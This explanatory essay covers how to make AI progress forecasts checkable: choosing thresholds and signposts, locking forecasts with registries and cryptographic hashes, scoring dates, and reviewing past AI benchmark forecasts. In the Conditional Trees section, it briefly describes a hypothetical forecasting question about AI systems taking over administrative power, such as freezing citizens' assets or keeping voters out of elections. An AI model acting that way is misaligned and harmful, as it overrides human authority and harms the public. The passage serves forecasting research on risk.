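In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold, though neither solved problem 6. People had argued over whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. Christiano explained in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the question, that he and Yudkowsky had each used looser wording early on. He eventually confirmed that the answer was yes, so Yudkowsky won on gold. The event Christiano gave a 4% chance did not happen by 2025, but Yudkowsky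 never gave it a probability, so we can't use that outcome to compare their forecasts.

Christiano had written that the gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. This would shift the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 2.3. Combined with his 8% probability of gold, it implies that he gave gold a probability of about 13% if a fast takeoff was coming and 6% if it wasn't. Four contests without gold would then have lowered his 30% only to about 28%.

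Before the result, Christiano also listed what it would not show. AI theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate, so the result could not test whether extrapolating trends works. Few people had invested in the field, so a sudden gain there would be little evidence about crowded and profitable fields, where he expects smooth progress. One commenter thought doubling the odds was far too large an update for a question to which neither man had given much effort, and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano agreed that a reader could reasonably update very little. Yudkowsky's forecast had also beaten only Christiano's, since another commenter had said 30%.

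The bet also had a loophole. A commenter who had served on the jury of a harder contest warned that ordinary equation solvers could handle most geometry problems. He thought a specialised program might score 35 of the 42 points in a favourable year such as 2015 while being far from able to solve problem 6. Among people, winning gold is correlated with being able to solve the hardest problems, but this need not hold for machines. The loophole could have decided the bet, but it didn't, because the 2025 systems were general language models.

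The medal is decent evidence that Christiano had underestimated AI in mathematics, but weak evidence about takeoff. Both men would have needed many more such bets to learn much about takeoff.

### Three ways to find an indicator

Military planners face a similar problem when they want early warning that a plan is going wrong. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, developed *assumption-based planning* for the US Army. The planner first lists the plan's assumptions, including unstated ones, then picks out those that are both load-bearing (the plan would have to change if they failed) and vulnerable (a plausible event could make them fail within the plan's lifetime). For each of these, the planner chooses *signposts*, which are events or thresholds that show the assumption becoming more or less safe. Finally, the planner adds actions to protect the assumption and others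 to prepare for its failure.

A signpost has to come early enough to be useful. Suppose a government assumes that AI won't manage month-long software projects before a new regulator opens. A signpost at a quarter of that time horizon leaves two doublings of warning. At the three rates METR gave in January, two doublings take between 6 and 13 months, so a regulator that takes two years to set up would need a lower signpost. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition*, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock similarly recommend clusters of forecasting questions whose answers give early signs of which imagined future is arriving.

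Planners choose signposts by judgement. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure how informative each candidate is. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three *superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records. Each gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. Each then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this estimate substantially. They considered some events on the assumption that an earlier one had happened, and these sequences form the branches of a tree.

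The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with exact criteria. For example, experts worried that AI systems might take over administrative power. One question counts this as having happened if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, among other possibilities. Eight superforecasters then gave a probability for each event and estimated how the answer would change their view of extinction.

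McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by *value of information*, which depends on the expected change in a forecaster's belief. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 10% and is considering two possible events. The first has a 2% chance of happening, and would raise the estimate to 50% if it happened or lower it to 9.2% if it didn't. The second has a 40% chance of happening, and would raise the estimate to 16% or lower it to 6%. Although the first event would change the estimate more if it happened, the second makes the better question because the average change is 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the first.

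Nine of the 13 questions that McCaslin and colleagues compared this way scored higher than all ten popular AI questions they took from forecasting websites. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But the websites' users had not written the popular questions to shed light on extinction, so beating them was not very hard. The scores also depend on eight people's guesses about how they would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030, as the questions resolve, whether forecasters update as they expected.

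The superforecasters, who were mostly sceptical, learned more from questions about concrete harm, while the worried experts tended to prefer questions about AI's abilities or whether developers had given AI the right aims. The samples were tiny, but the difference makes sense, so a forecaster should ask whose mind a threshold could change. Anyone can forecast four of the most informative indicators, alone and paired with the extinction question, in *Conditional Trees* (2024) on Metaculus, a website where people record and score forecasts.

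Another approach starts with an indicator's past records. Katja Grace and others at AI Impacts used it to study sudden technological progress, measuring each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. They judged which trend best described the past records, calculated how far each new record stood above that trend, and divided the gap by the trend's yearly rate. They looked for jumps of at least ten years, treated those above a hundred as large, and found about ten clear cases of large jumps, including the first nuclear weapons.

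This gives a forecaster a threshold that works for any indicator. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend, far short of a discontinuity by this criterion. But the result depends heavily on the choice of scale. Suppose an indicator doubles from 32 to 64 in one year and then jumps to 1,024 the next. On a logarithmic scale, the trend predicts 128, so the jump is three doublings, or three years, ahead of the trend. On a linear scale, the trend adds 32 a year and predicts 96, so the jump is 29 years ahead. Anyone who uses this criterion needs to fix the scale and the baseline as well as the ten-year threshold.

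### A low threshold as well as a high one

A forecaster who names only a high threshold risks little. If an enthusiast gives 20% to an AI planning a whole wedding by the end of the year and a sceptic gives 5%, a failure moves the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. The enthusiast risks much more with a low threshold. If the enthusiast gives 80% to an AI planning a child's birthday party and the sceptic gives 30%, a failure moves the odds by a factor of 0.70/0.20, or 3.5.

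The wedding and the party come from Ajeya Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), but the sceptic's numbers are invented. Cotra's January 2026 forecasts included, in each of five areas, one task with a probability of about 80% and a harder one with a probability of about 20%. By mid-August it was unclear whether any AI could manage the party, and the wedding was far off. This pair works well because the two tasks differ widely in difficulty, so the results show roughly how capable AI is.

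The pair of thresholds for video worked less well. The low threshold was a coherent four-minute film made from a one-paragraph prompt, and the high one was a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry. AI had not clearly met either by August, but Cotra suspected that most of the difficulty lay in the first four minutes and concluded that she had set the thresholds too close together. A film that meets the high threshold more or less meets the low one too, so her probabilities implied a 60% chance that AI would meet only the low one by the end of the year, which is high for such a narrow gap.

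She also points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. If so, when AI meets a list of clear-cut thresholds faster than expected, forecasters should hesitate before concluding that it is progressing as quickly on everything else.

### A composite threshold that aged badly

Forecasters sometimes combine several tests to try to capture a broad idea. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* requires one system to pass four tests, and Metaculus now uses the same question to forecast "weakly general AI".

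| Component | What the system must do | How it has aged |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, by seeming human in a text conversation | Badly: the contest has not run since 2019 |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a robust set of sentences where common sense settles what a pronoun refers to | Badly: models have largely mastered such tests, and many of the sentences are online |
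| SAT maths | Reach the 75th percentile from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Badly: GPT-4 passed the score in 2023, and outsiders can't check the training data |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Learn this Atari game and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Fairly well as a challenge, but few developers still use it |

The system must also be "unified", which means, for instance, that it can explain its answer to an SAT problem. In 2020 this requirement ruled out a bundle of four specialist programs. It is less clear how it applies to a language model that calls other programs, which is one reason a forecast has to specify the model's harness.

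The system must pass every test, so the question can't resolve until the last one is passed. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest because it is the only one in which someone actively tries to expose the machine. A bettor on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* instead named *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement that a single system pass every test. Either could delay resolution for years after most people agree that AI is general in the ordinary sense, because nobody with a suitable system bothers to run the test.

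Something like this seems to have happened in the forecasts. When that betting market opened, the median forecast on Metaculus was October 2025. It had moved to May 2027 by July 2025, as Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) shows, and to August 2028 a year later. The forecast date became nearly 16 months later in that last year, even though AI improved a great deal. Metaculus lets the question's author and two experts rule on disputed cases, which may solve the problem. But if a forecaster published a separate date for each component, readers could see which one was late.

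### Can anyone name the milestones beforehand?

In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017), Yudkowsky described asking a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One suggested a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking them, and the other suggested a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas. Yudkowsky concluded that even experts can't tell which achievements are near, and that no milestone short of general AI itself will convince everyone that it is close.

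The Winograd forecast held for the two years it covered, but researchers reported scores of 90% later in 2019. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a confident expert may be only months from being wrong. Yet the panellist had named an indicator, a threshold and a date, so anyone could check the answer.

Katja Grace replied in "Beyond Fire Alarms" (2021) that people often act on ambiguous evidence without waiting for an alarm that everyone recognises. If she is right, a lack of unmistakable milestones matters less for policy than Yudkowsky thought. It matters less for forecasting too, because a threshold only has to separate two views, not convince everybody. Yudkowsky's search with Christiano still partly supports his view. After long discussion, the best question they agreed on would yield about 0.05 bits of information on average. They also looked for a near-term event that Yudkowsky thought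 very unlikely and Christiano didn't, and found no clear example.

### Does capability have a scale?

Lewis (2026) raises a different objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He thinks tests can show that one AI model is better than another, but not by how much. The distances between models on the ECI, for example, depend on the curve that Ho and colleagues assumed, and a different curve could fit the scores about as well. Time horizons are measured in hours, which seem more solid, but Lewis notes that if horizons double every six months, the gain in the last seven months is larger than all the progress before that. Few people would accept this as a description of AI in general.

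This is a much bigger problem for slopes than for thresholds. Suppose the best time horizon in four successive years is 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The yearly gain keeps doubling if it is measured in hours, but is constant if it is measured in doublings, which makes the slope ratio one. On both scales, the best model reaches eight hours in the fourth year. Any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order leaves that date unchanged, so Lewis's objection doesn't undermine a forecast of when an indicator will reach a threshold. A forecast of a turning point, however, depends on the scale.

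But Lewis also warns that a threshold can hide the difficulty. A forecaster who predicts when horizons will reach a month still has to show that a month-long horizon means something, such as that AI can do a month of real work. A commenter who runs a panel that assesses AI progress by threshold concedes this and calls the problem unsolved.

Other commenters were less troubled. One pointed out that temperature scales based on different physical effects agree only at the points where people make them agree. He wrote that engineers list the outcomes they need and the quantities they can measure, then keep testing whether the measurements predict the outcomes. He recommended narrower questions, such as how likely an AI is to help a terrorist produce a new virus. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly advises tracking milestones instead of combining them into one number. Another commenter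 argued that the ECI and time horizons measure the same thing in different units, so linear growth in one is exponential growth in the other. That may explain why their charts look so different, but a forecaster would still have to decide which unit to use for a slope.

A commenter who liked revenue as an indicator added that, if the trend continued, in about three years Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy combined. This extrapolation is absurd even though dollars are a good scale.

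For time horizons, a forecaster can at least estimate how much the choice of people timed matters. Lewis notes that people of different ability take very different times over the same task. If the people METR timed were half as fast as the professionals a forecaster had in mind, every measured horizon would be twice as long, and the indicator would cross its threshold one doubling time too early. At METR's January rates, that is between three and six and a half months.

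## How is a forecast locked so that it cannot be altered or dropped?

A good threshold is of little use if the forecaster can change it later, or report the forecast only if it comes true. In May 1995 the physicist Didier Sornette told the fund manager Jean-Pierre Aguilar that Japanese government bonds would crash at the end of the month. Aguilar bought a million dollars' worth of options that would pay off in a crash, but none came. In October 1997 a bet that share prices would fall, made with the same method, paid five to one. Sornette co-wrote two papers that presented the win as evidence and didn't mention the bonds. Laloux, Potters and colleagues, including Aguilar, made the failure public in *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* (1998). They pointed out that one success in at least two attempts is not statistically significant.

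Readers of those two papers could not have known about the bond forecast, because it was private. Sornette later designed an experiment to rule out this kind of omission, with tools available to any forecaster.

### Registries, timestamps and hashes

The simplest way to lock a forecast is to publish it somewhere its author doesn't control. The doomsday equation, for example, was published in a journal issue. Public registries do this more systematically, with an independent body that dates and preserves each entry in a database. Medical researchers use ClinicalTrials.gov, and a course by the University of Oslo (2022) lists similar registries for animal research and the social sciences.

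A registry only helps if people use it in time. In *The preregistration halo*, Collins cites a 2020 review of the American economists' registry by Abrams, Libgober and List. Economists had registered fewer than 10% of their randomised trials, and only half of those before the intervention began. Most entries lacked detail.

A forecaster who doesn't want to use a registry can rely on any independent timestamp, such as the date a preprint server or web archive gives a document. But publishing a forecast can affect the outcome. A forecast of a crash can move prices, and an industry can adopt a forecast as its schedule, as chip makers did with Moore's law. In such cases the forecaster needs to keep the text private for now and be able to prove later that it existed at the time.

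In 1610, Galileo tried to lock a claim by sending Johannes Kepler a jumble of letters that concealed a discovery about Saturn. Kepler rearranged them into a sentence about two moons of Mars. An anagram is therefore a poor way to lock a forecast, because the same letters can spell out more than one claim.

Publishing a *cryptographic hash* of the forecast is a much better way to lock it. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 function always produces 64 characters, and changing one comma in the text produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text, or to find two texts with the same string. The forecaster publishes the string now and the text later, and anyone can run the function on the text to check that the two match. It's wise to add some random characters to the text before hashing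 it, because a reader might otherwise find the forecast by guessing. If a forecast names one of 200 assets and one of 365 days, there are only 73,000 possible sentences, and a reader could hash them all in moments to see which one matches.

The choice of hash function matters too, because if several documents can be given the same hash, a forecaster can later reveal whichever one proved right. In November 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger showed that MD5, an older function then still in wide use, was broken in this way. They prepared twelve documents with the same hash, each naming a different winner of the 2008 US presidential election, and published the hash as proof that they had predicted the result.

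### Many sealed forecasts, one opened

A published hash can prove that a text existed by a certain date, but not that its author wrote no others. Someone who wants to look prescient about ten yes-or-no questions can write 1,024 documents, one for each combination of answers, publish all the hashes in scattered places, and later reveal only the document that got every answer right. Faking foresight about a date is easier, since 120 documents cover every month of the next ten years.

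The cheat also works without covering every possible outcome. A forecaster who seals 20 independent predictions, each with a 5% chance of coming true, has a 64% chance of getting at least one right.

To keep failed forecasts from being hidden, a forecaster can declare at the start how many forecasts there are and promise to reveal them all, with any that stay sealed counting as failures. Putting them all in one document with one hash is better, because the forecaster then can't reveal one without the others. Readers must still trust that the forecaster hasn't published another set of hashes under another name. The forecaster can reduce that worry by committing to a rule, such as a forecast for each of 50 named assets on the first Monday of every quarter, so that readers would notice a gap.

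### The Financial Bubble Experiment

Sornette's group at ETH Zurich, the Financial Crisis Observatory, began its experiment on 2 November 2009 by publishing the hashes of three forecasts. The group first used MD5, then added two stronger hashes four days later after people raised concerns about MD5. It added a fourth forecast on 23 December. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) promised in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* to reveal every forecast in May 2010, whether it had succeeded or failed, and said they were running no similar experiment elsewhere. A preprint server dated each version of the document and kept the old ones.

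They wanted to test whether one can identify a bubble before it ends, and whether one can forecast when it will end better than chance would. The method resembles the doomsday equation, which Sornette had also studied. In a bubble, they think, buyers imitate one another and the price P grows faster than an exponential until a critical time t_c:

$$\ln P = A + B\,(t_c-t)^m + C\,(t_c-t)^m\cos\big(\omega\ln(t_c-t)-\phi\big)$$

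The second term, with B negative and m between 0 and 1, makes the growth steepen as t_c approaches. The third term adds swings that come faster and faster. The formula has seven constants, including t_c.

Each week the group scanned thousands of price series and fitted the formula to many stretches of each, with different start and end dates. Every good fit gave a slightly different t_c. The group used the spread of these dates to set a window with a 60% chance of containing the end of the bubble, and a wider one with a 90% chance.

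The group judged the results in several ways, including whether growth clearly slowed during the forecast window and whether the largest price drop began in it.

| Asset | 60% window | Growth slowed in the window? | Largest fall began in the window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 Oct – 29 Nov 2009 | Yes | No, about two weeks after the 90% window |
| European corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009 – 16 Jan 2010 | No, one to two months before publication | No real fall (0.7% at most) |
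| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 – 25 Feb 2010 | Yes | Yes, 13% |
| Cotton futures | 31 Dec 2009 – 16 Mar 2010 | No clear change | Yes, 12%, then a strong rebound |

Two of the four assets pass each test, but only gold passes both. A lenient judge who accepted a pass on either test would count three successes. Swissinfo's *Test may burst myth around financial bubbles* reported that all four assets had shown a clear shift inside the window or shortly before it. The group itself was more cautious and concluded that the cotton bubble was probably still growing.

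This disagreement was possible because the group had locked the dates but not the resolution rule. Sornette and colleagues admitted in 2009 that they would have liked to define success precisely, but they left that for later. They also did not define "better than chance". A useful control would have been to apply the same windows to assets the scan had rejected and count how many of those slowed or fell. Without one, the gold forecast is hard to assess, because its 90% window ran for nearly eleven months and a fall somewhere in that time would be unremarkable. The Brazilian window had also opened two weeks before the forecast came out.

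In Volume II of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) named seven bubbles and gave windows for four. This time they put all the forecasts in one document with a single hash, so nobody could reveal only the successful ones. In Volume III, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) named 27 bubbles and gave windows for 25, based on prices up to 10 November 2010. They later graded each forecast −1, 0 or 1 and called the grades "somewhat subjective". At least 15 of the 25 windows got the top grade and at least three got the lowest.

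This sample is much larger, but its 15 successes are closer to one correct forecast than to fifteen, because share indices from London to Hong Kong tend to fall together. At least 20 of the 25 assets, including at least 13 of the successes, had a major correction within three days of 10 November. Some of those falls may also have begun before the group posted its hash on 12 November. Woodard and colleagues marked the affected assets in their table.

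Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010) argue in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* that published windows were probably too narrow. They made 1,000 artificial series that followed the formula, with noise like that before Hong Kong's 1987 crash. Estimates of t_c from single series had a standard deviation of about half the time remaining, so if the best estimate is that a bubble has 60 days left, a 95% window runs from today to 120 days away. They argue that varying the start and end of the data shows how much the estimate of t_c changes, which may differ from how far it is from the true value.

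Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011), in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, replied that a better fitting procedure deals with the problem. In their artificial series, with 60 days left, the standard deviation was about 20 days, or a third of the remaining time. That is an improvement, but both tests assume that prices follow the formula, which is what is in doubt. Sornette and colleagues also describe the formula as a model of bubbles, not of crashes, since a bubble can end in a smooth transition. This is reasonable as economics, but it makes a written definition of "the end" more necessary.

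### Parkfield and the earthquake forecasters

Seismologists had already seen the value of a clear resolution rule at Parkfield, California, where earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, about 22 years apart on average. William Bakun and Allan Lindh (1985), in "The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment", expected the next one around 1988. The US Geological Survey estimated a 95% chance that it would strike by 1993, and researchers covered the area with instruments.

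The earthquake came on 28 September 2004. It was the right size and on the right stretch of fault, but more than a decade late. Nobody could argue that the forecast had succeeded, because the place, magnitude and deadline were all on record.

The window was too narrow partly because of a choice about the data. Only 12 years separate 1922 from 1934, and Bakun and Lindh treated the 1934 earthquake as one that had come early, so it didn't widen their estimate. A standard calculation that keeps all five gaps, and allows for there being only five, gives a standard deviation of about seven years and puts the 95% mark around 2005. (That calculation has the benefit of hindsight. But all five gaps were available in 1985.)

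The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international network founded in the 2000s, leaves forecasters far fewer choices. It divides a region into small cells and asks for the expected number of earthquakes of each magnitude in each cell over a set period. Forecasters submit either the numbers or the code that generates them, and a testing centre runs the code. The centre names the earthquake catalogue in advance because seismologists revise magnitudes after an earthquake, much as statisticians revise the figures that recession forecasters use.

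The network grew out of a contest in California that covered the five years from 2006. All the entrants forecast earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 and above in the same cells, and 31 occurred. The most successful model, by Agnès Helmstetter and colleagues, assumed that larger earthquakes would occur where small ones had been frequent. No entrant could choose the region or the scoring method afterwards, or withdraw a bad forecast. The drawback is that, unlike the Parkfield forecast, these forecasts give rates and hardly ever a specific date.

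### Scoring a date

It's better to divide the future into periods and give each one a probability, with a last entry for "later or never", than to forecast a single date. A single date is almost sure to be wrong and doesn't specify how large an error would be acceptable. Suppose two forecasters in 2026 assign such probabilities to the year in which an indicator first reaches a threshold, and it does so in 2029.

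| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Later or never | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 0.88 | 2.3 bits |
| Bold | 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1.92 | 6.6 bits |

The *Brier score* counts the period that came true as 1 and the others as 0, and adds up the squared gaps between these and the probabilities. For the cautious forecaster, this is

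$$0.2^2 + 0.4^2 + (1-0.2)^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.88$$

The *logarithmic score* uses only the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The cautious forecaster gave it 20%, for a score of log₂(1/0.2), or 2.3 bits. Lower is better for both the logarithmic and Brier scores. If the indicator had crossed the threshold in 2028 instead, the bold forecaster would have scored much better, with a Brier score of 0.001 against the cautious forecaster's 0.48.

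On either score, forecasters can expect to do best by stating the probabilities they believe. The logarithmic score penalizes misplaced certainty more severely, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

Neither score gives the bold forecaster any credit for being off by only a year. The *ranked probability score* does, because it compares the forecast chance that the event has happened by the end of each year with whether it has. The bold forecaster gets 0.96, while someone who had put the 97% on 2027 would get 1.90. Kurzweil wanted credit for predictions that came true slightly late, and a rule like this, if chosen in 1999, would have given him some without dispute.

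If the deadline passes and nothing has happened, the forecasters are scored on the probability they gave to "later or never" in the last column, which was 20% for one and 1% for the other. The Parkfield forecast left 5% for no earthquake by the deadline, so anyone could have given it a penalty of 4.3 bits in 1993, eleven years before the earthquake. Leaving such cases out as "still pending" would hide the worst errors of people who expect things too early, because they have the most forecasts pending.

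### Changing a forecast without erasing it

Forecasters sometimes have a good reason to amend a forecast. They may find the wording ambiguous, a source may stop publishing, or a contest may stop awarding its prizes, as the Loebner contest did. An amendment does no harm if readers can see its date, the old and new wording, the reason, and what data the forecaster had already seen. The original should still get its own score, because otherwise a forecaster could replace each bad forecast just before it failed.

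The bubble experiment handled this well because each new version of its document repeated all the earlier hashes and the first version stayed online. A forecaster without a server that keeps old versions can put the hash of each log entry into the next one. Changing an old entry would then change its hash, which would no longer match the one recorded in the next entry.

Someone still has to compare the locked forecast with what is later reported. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with what the researchers had registered or planned. Only nine had reported their outcomes properly. The others had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so, although editors could have read the original plans.

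### Does locking change the results?

Two comparisons suggest that registration makes a difference, perhaps a large one. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when registration had become normal, only two did. Trials this expensive seldom go unpublished, so if registration caused the drop, it probably did so by stopping researchers from switching the main outcome after seeing the data.

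But no one assigned trials to register or not, and much else changed around 2000. More heart patients were already taking effective drugs, which left less for a new one to improve, and researchers may have tested the most promising treatments first. The comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of these other changes, which is the same difficulty faced by the economists who credited the oil shock.

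The second comparison is with *registered reports* in psychology, where a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 registered reports, compared with 96% of a random sample of 152 ordinary papers.

The groups differ in more than format. Many early registered reports repeated older experiments that people doubted, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they are less sure of. Still, 96% is suspiciously high even without a comparison. If every hypothesis in psychology were true, and every study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, honest reporting would give 80% positive results. Scheel and colleagues think it plausible that registered reports reduce selective publication, false positives or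 both.

A registered report both locks the plan and guarantees publication, so we can't tell from the 44% which matters more. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) compared pre-registered papers of all kinds with ordinary ones and found a much smaller gap, 64% against 79%. The samples differ, so this is only a hint, but it suggests that a good part of the effect comes from the guarantee to publish. In forecasting, this guarantee corresponds to the duty to reveal every forecast.

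### Can a lock help a weak theory?

Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, defend pre-registration mainly as a way to keep predictions separate from explanations made up after the results are known. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that this misses the real problem, because what we can learn from a statistical test depends entirely on how well the statistical model represents the theory. If the model represents the theory only loosely, fixing the analysis in advance does little good. They also see little reason to expect that writing plans down will lead researchers to better theories.

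*Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) answers that pre-registration is a form of harm reduction that can limit the damage from bad habits without curing their cause. *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”* argues similarly. Its author agrees with nearly all of the critics' main points and accepts that a strong theory would leave the analyst little room to choose. But few researchers have such a theory, and even astrophysicists put a barrier between the analyst and the data. Lakens (2025) adds that the critics contradict one another, because some think good theory makes the statistical problems irrelevant while others object to pre-registration for the opposite reason.

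Forecasters can ignore part of this dispute. A psychologist needs a theory to interpret a significant difference between two groups, but a forecast that population will pass ten billion by 2008 can be judged right or wrong without one. A forecaster with no theory can therefore build up a good record that readers can use.

The rest of the criticism also applies here. The critics' worry about statistical models is similar to a worry about the choice of indicator, since a locked threshold on a poor indicator is still a poor guide to what people care about. The bubble experiment locked its forecasts well with hashes but did not define when a bubble ends.

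Yet weak theory is also a reason to lock a forecast. Bakun and Lindh's simple idea, that the fault near Parkfield breaks at fairly regular intervals, seemed to fit more than a century of records. Pre-registration let seismologists see by 1993 that something was wrong with the idea, although it did not improve the idea itself.

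## How have AI forecasts fixed in advance turned out?

Forecasts about AI benchmarks usually resolve within one to three years, whereas seismologists waited 19 years for the earthquake that tested their Parkfield forecast. A fair number of AI benchmark forecasts that were fixed in advance therefore already have results.

### Two early surprises

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score any model would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems released by Steinhardt's group, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters expected 12.7% by mid-2022 and over 50% by mid-2025. The best score in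 mid-2022 was 50.3%.

The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions (57% forecast, 68% reached), and slightly underestimated it on a video benchmark. They slightly overestimated progress on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether a model can recognise images altered to fool it.

The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva model, whose results appeared on 30 June 2022, the day the forecast resolved. The best score until then had been about 7%, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the 12.7% forecast look too optimistic. The forecasters still underestimated progress, since they hadn't expected 50% for another three years, but whether a forecast looks too high or too low can depend on the exact date it resolves.

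Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made them look more certain than they were. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% by 2026.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) he reports that the best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Steinhardt had also recorded his reasons, which let him check them afterwards. He had correctly named most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that larger models would also train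 on more data.

Two details complicate this success. A technique that would have added about ten points on MATH didn't count because it used training data that the rules disallowed. Also, a few people can already know the result being forecast. One forecaster commented that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI performance. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

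| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters | Odds shift towards experts by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts' 8.6% for gold is close to the 8% Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky. The four results would together move the odds towards the experts by a factor of about 65 if they were independent, but the real shift is much smaller because the same advances in language models produced all four.

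Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, but the experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air that year was 0.6 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

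Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

### Forecasts by people who build or study models

An AI company has an advantage over these forecasters because it decides how much computing power to use. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the method. The company measured how often smaller models solved each problem, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted the curve

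$$-\,\text{average of}\,\log(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha\,C^{-k}$$

C is the computing power used in training, and α and k are positive constants. As C grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the pass rate approaches 100%.

OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. Its prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one shown in its chart, and nearly as accurate for four others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

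This is a real but limited forecast. OpenAI doesn't say where it registered the predictions, so outsiders have to trust the company about the date. It left out the 15 hardest problems because smaller models solve them too rarely for anyone to estimate a pass rate, yet a new ability would show up first on those problems. The forecast also assumed a known amount of computing power, so it didn't cover when anyone would build such a model. The same report also shows that extrapolating a trend can fail. On one test of reasoning, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

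In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) based their forecasts on the scores of about 100 public models, because outsiders rarely know how much computing power a company has used. A single factor, which they interpreted as general capability, explained nearly 80% of the variation across standard benchmarks. They used that factor and a few smaller ones to predict how models would do on more complex tasks. A curve fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 closely matched GPT-4's performance on multi-step tasks.

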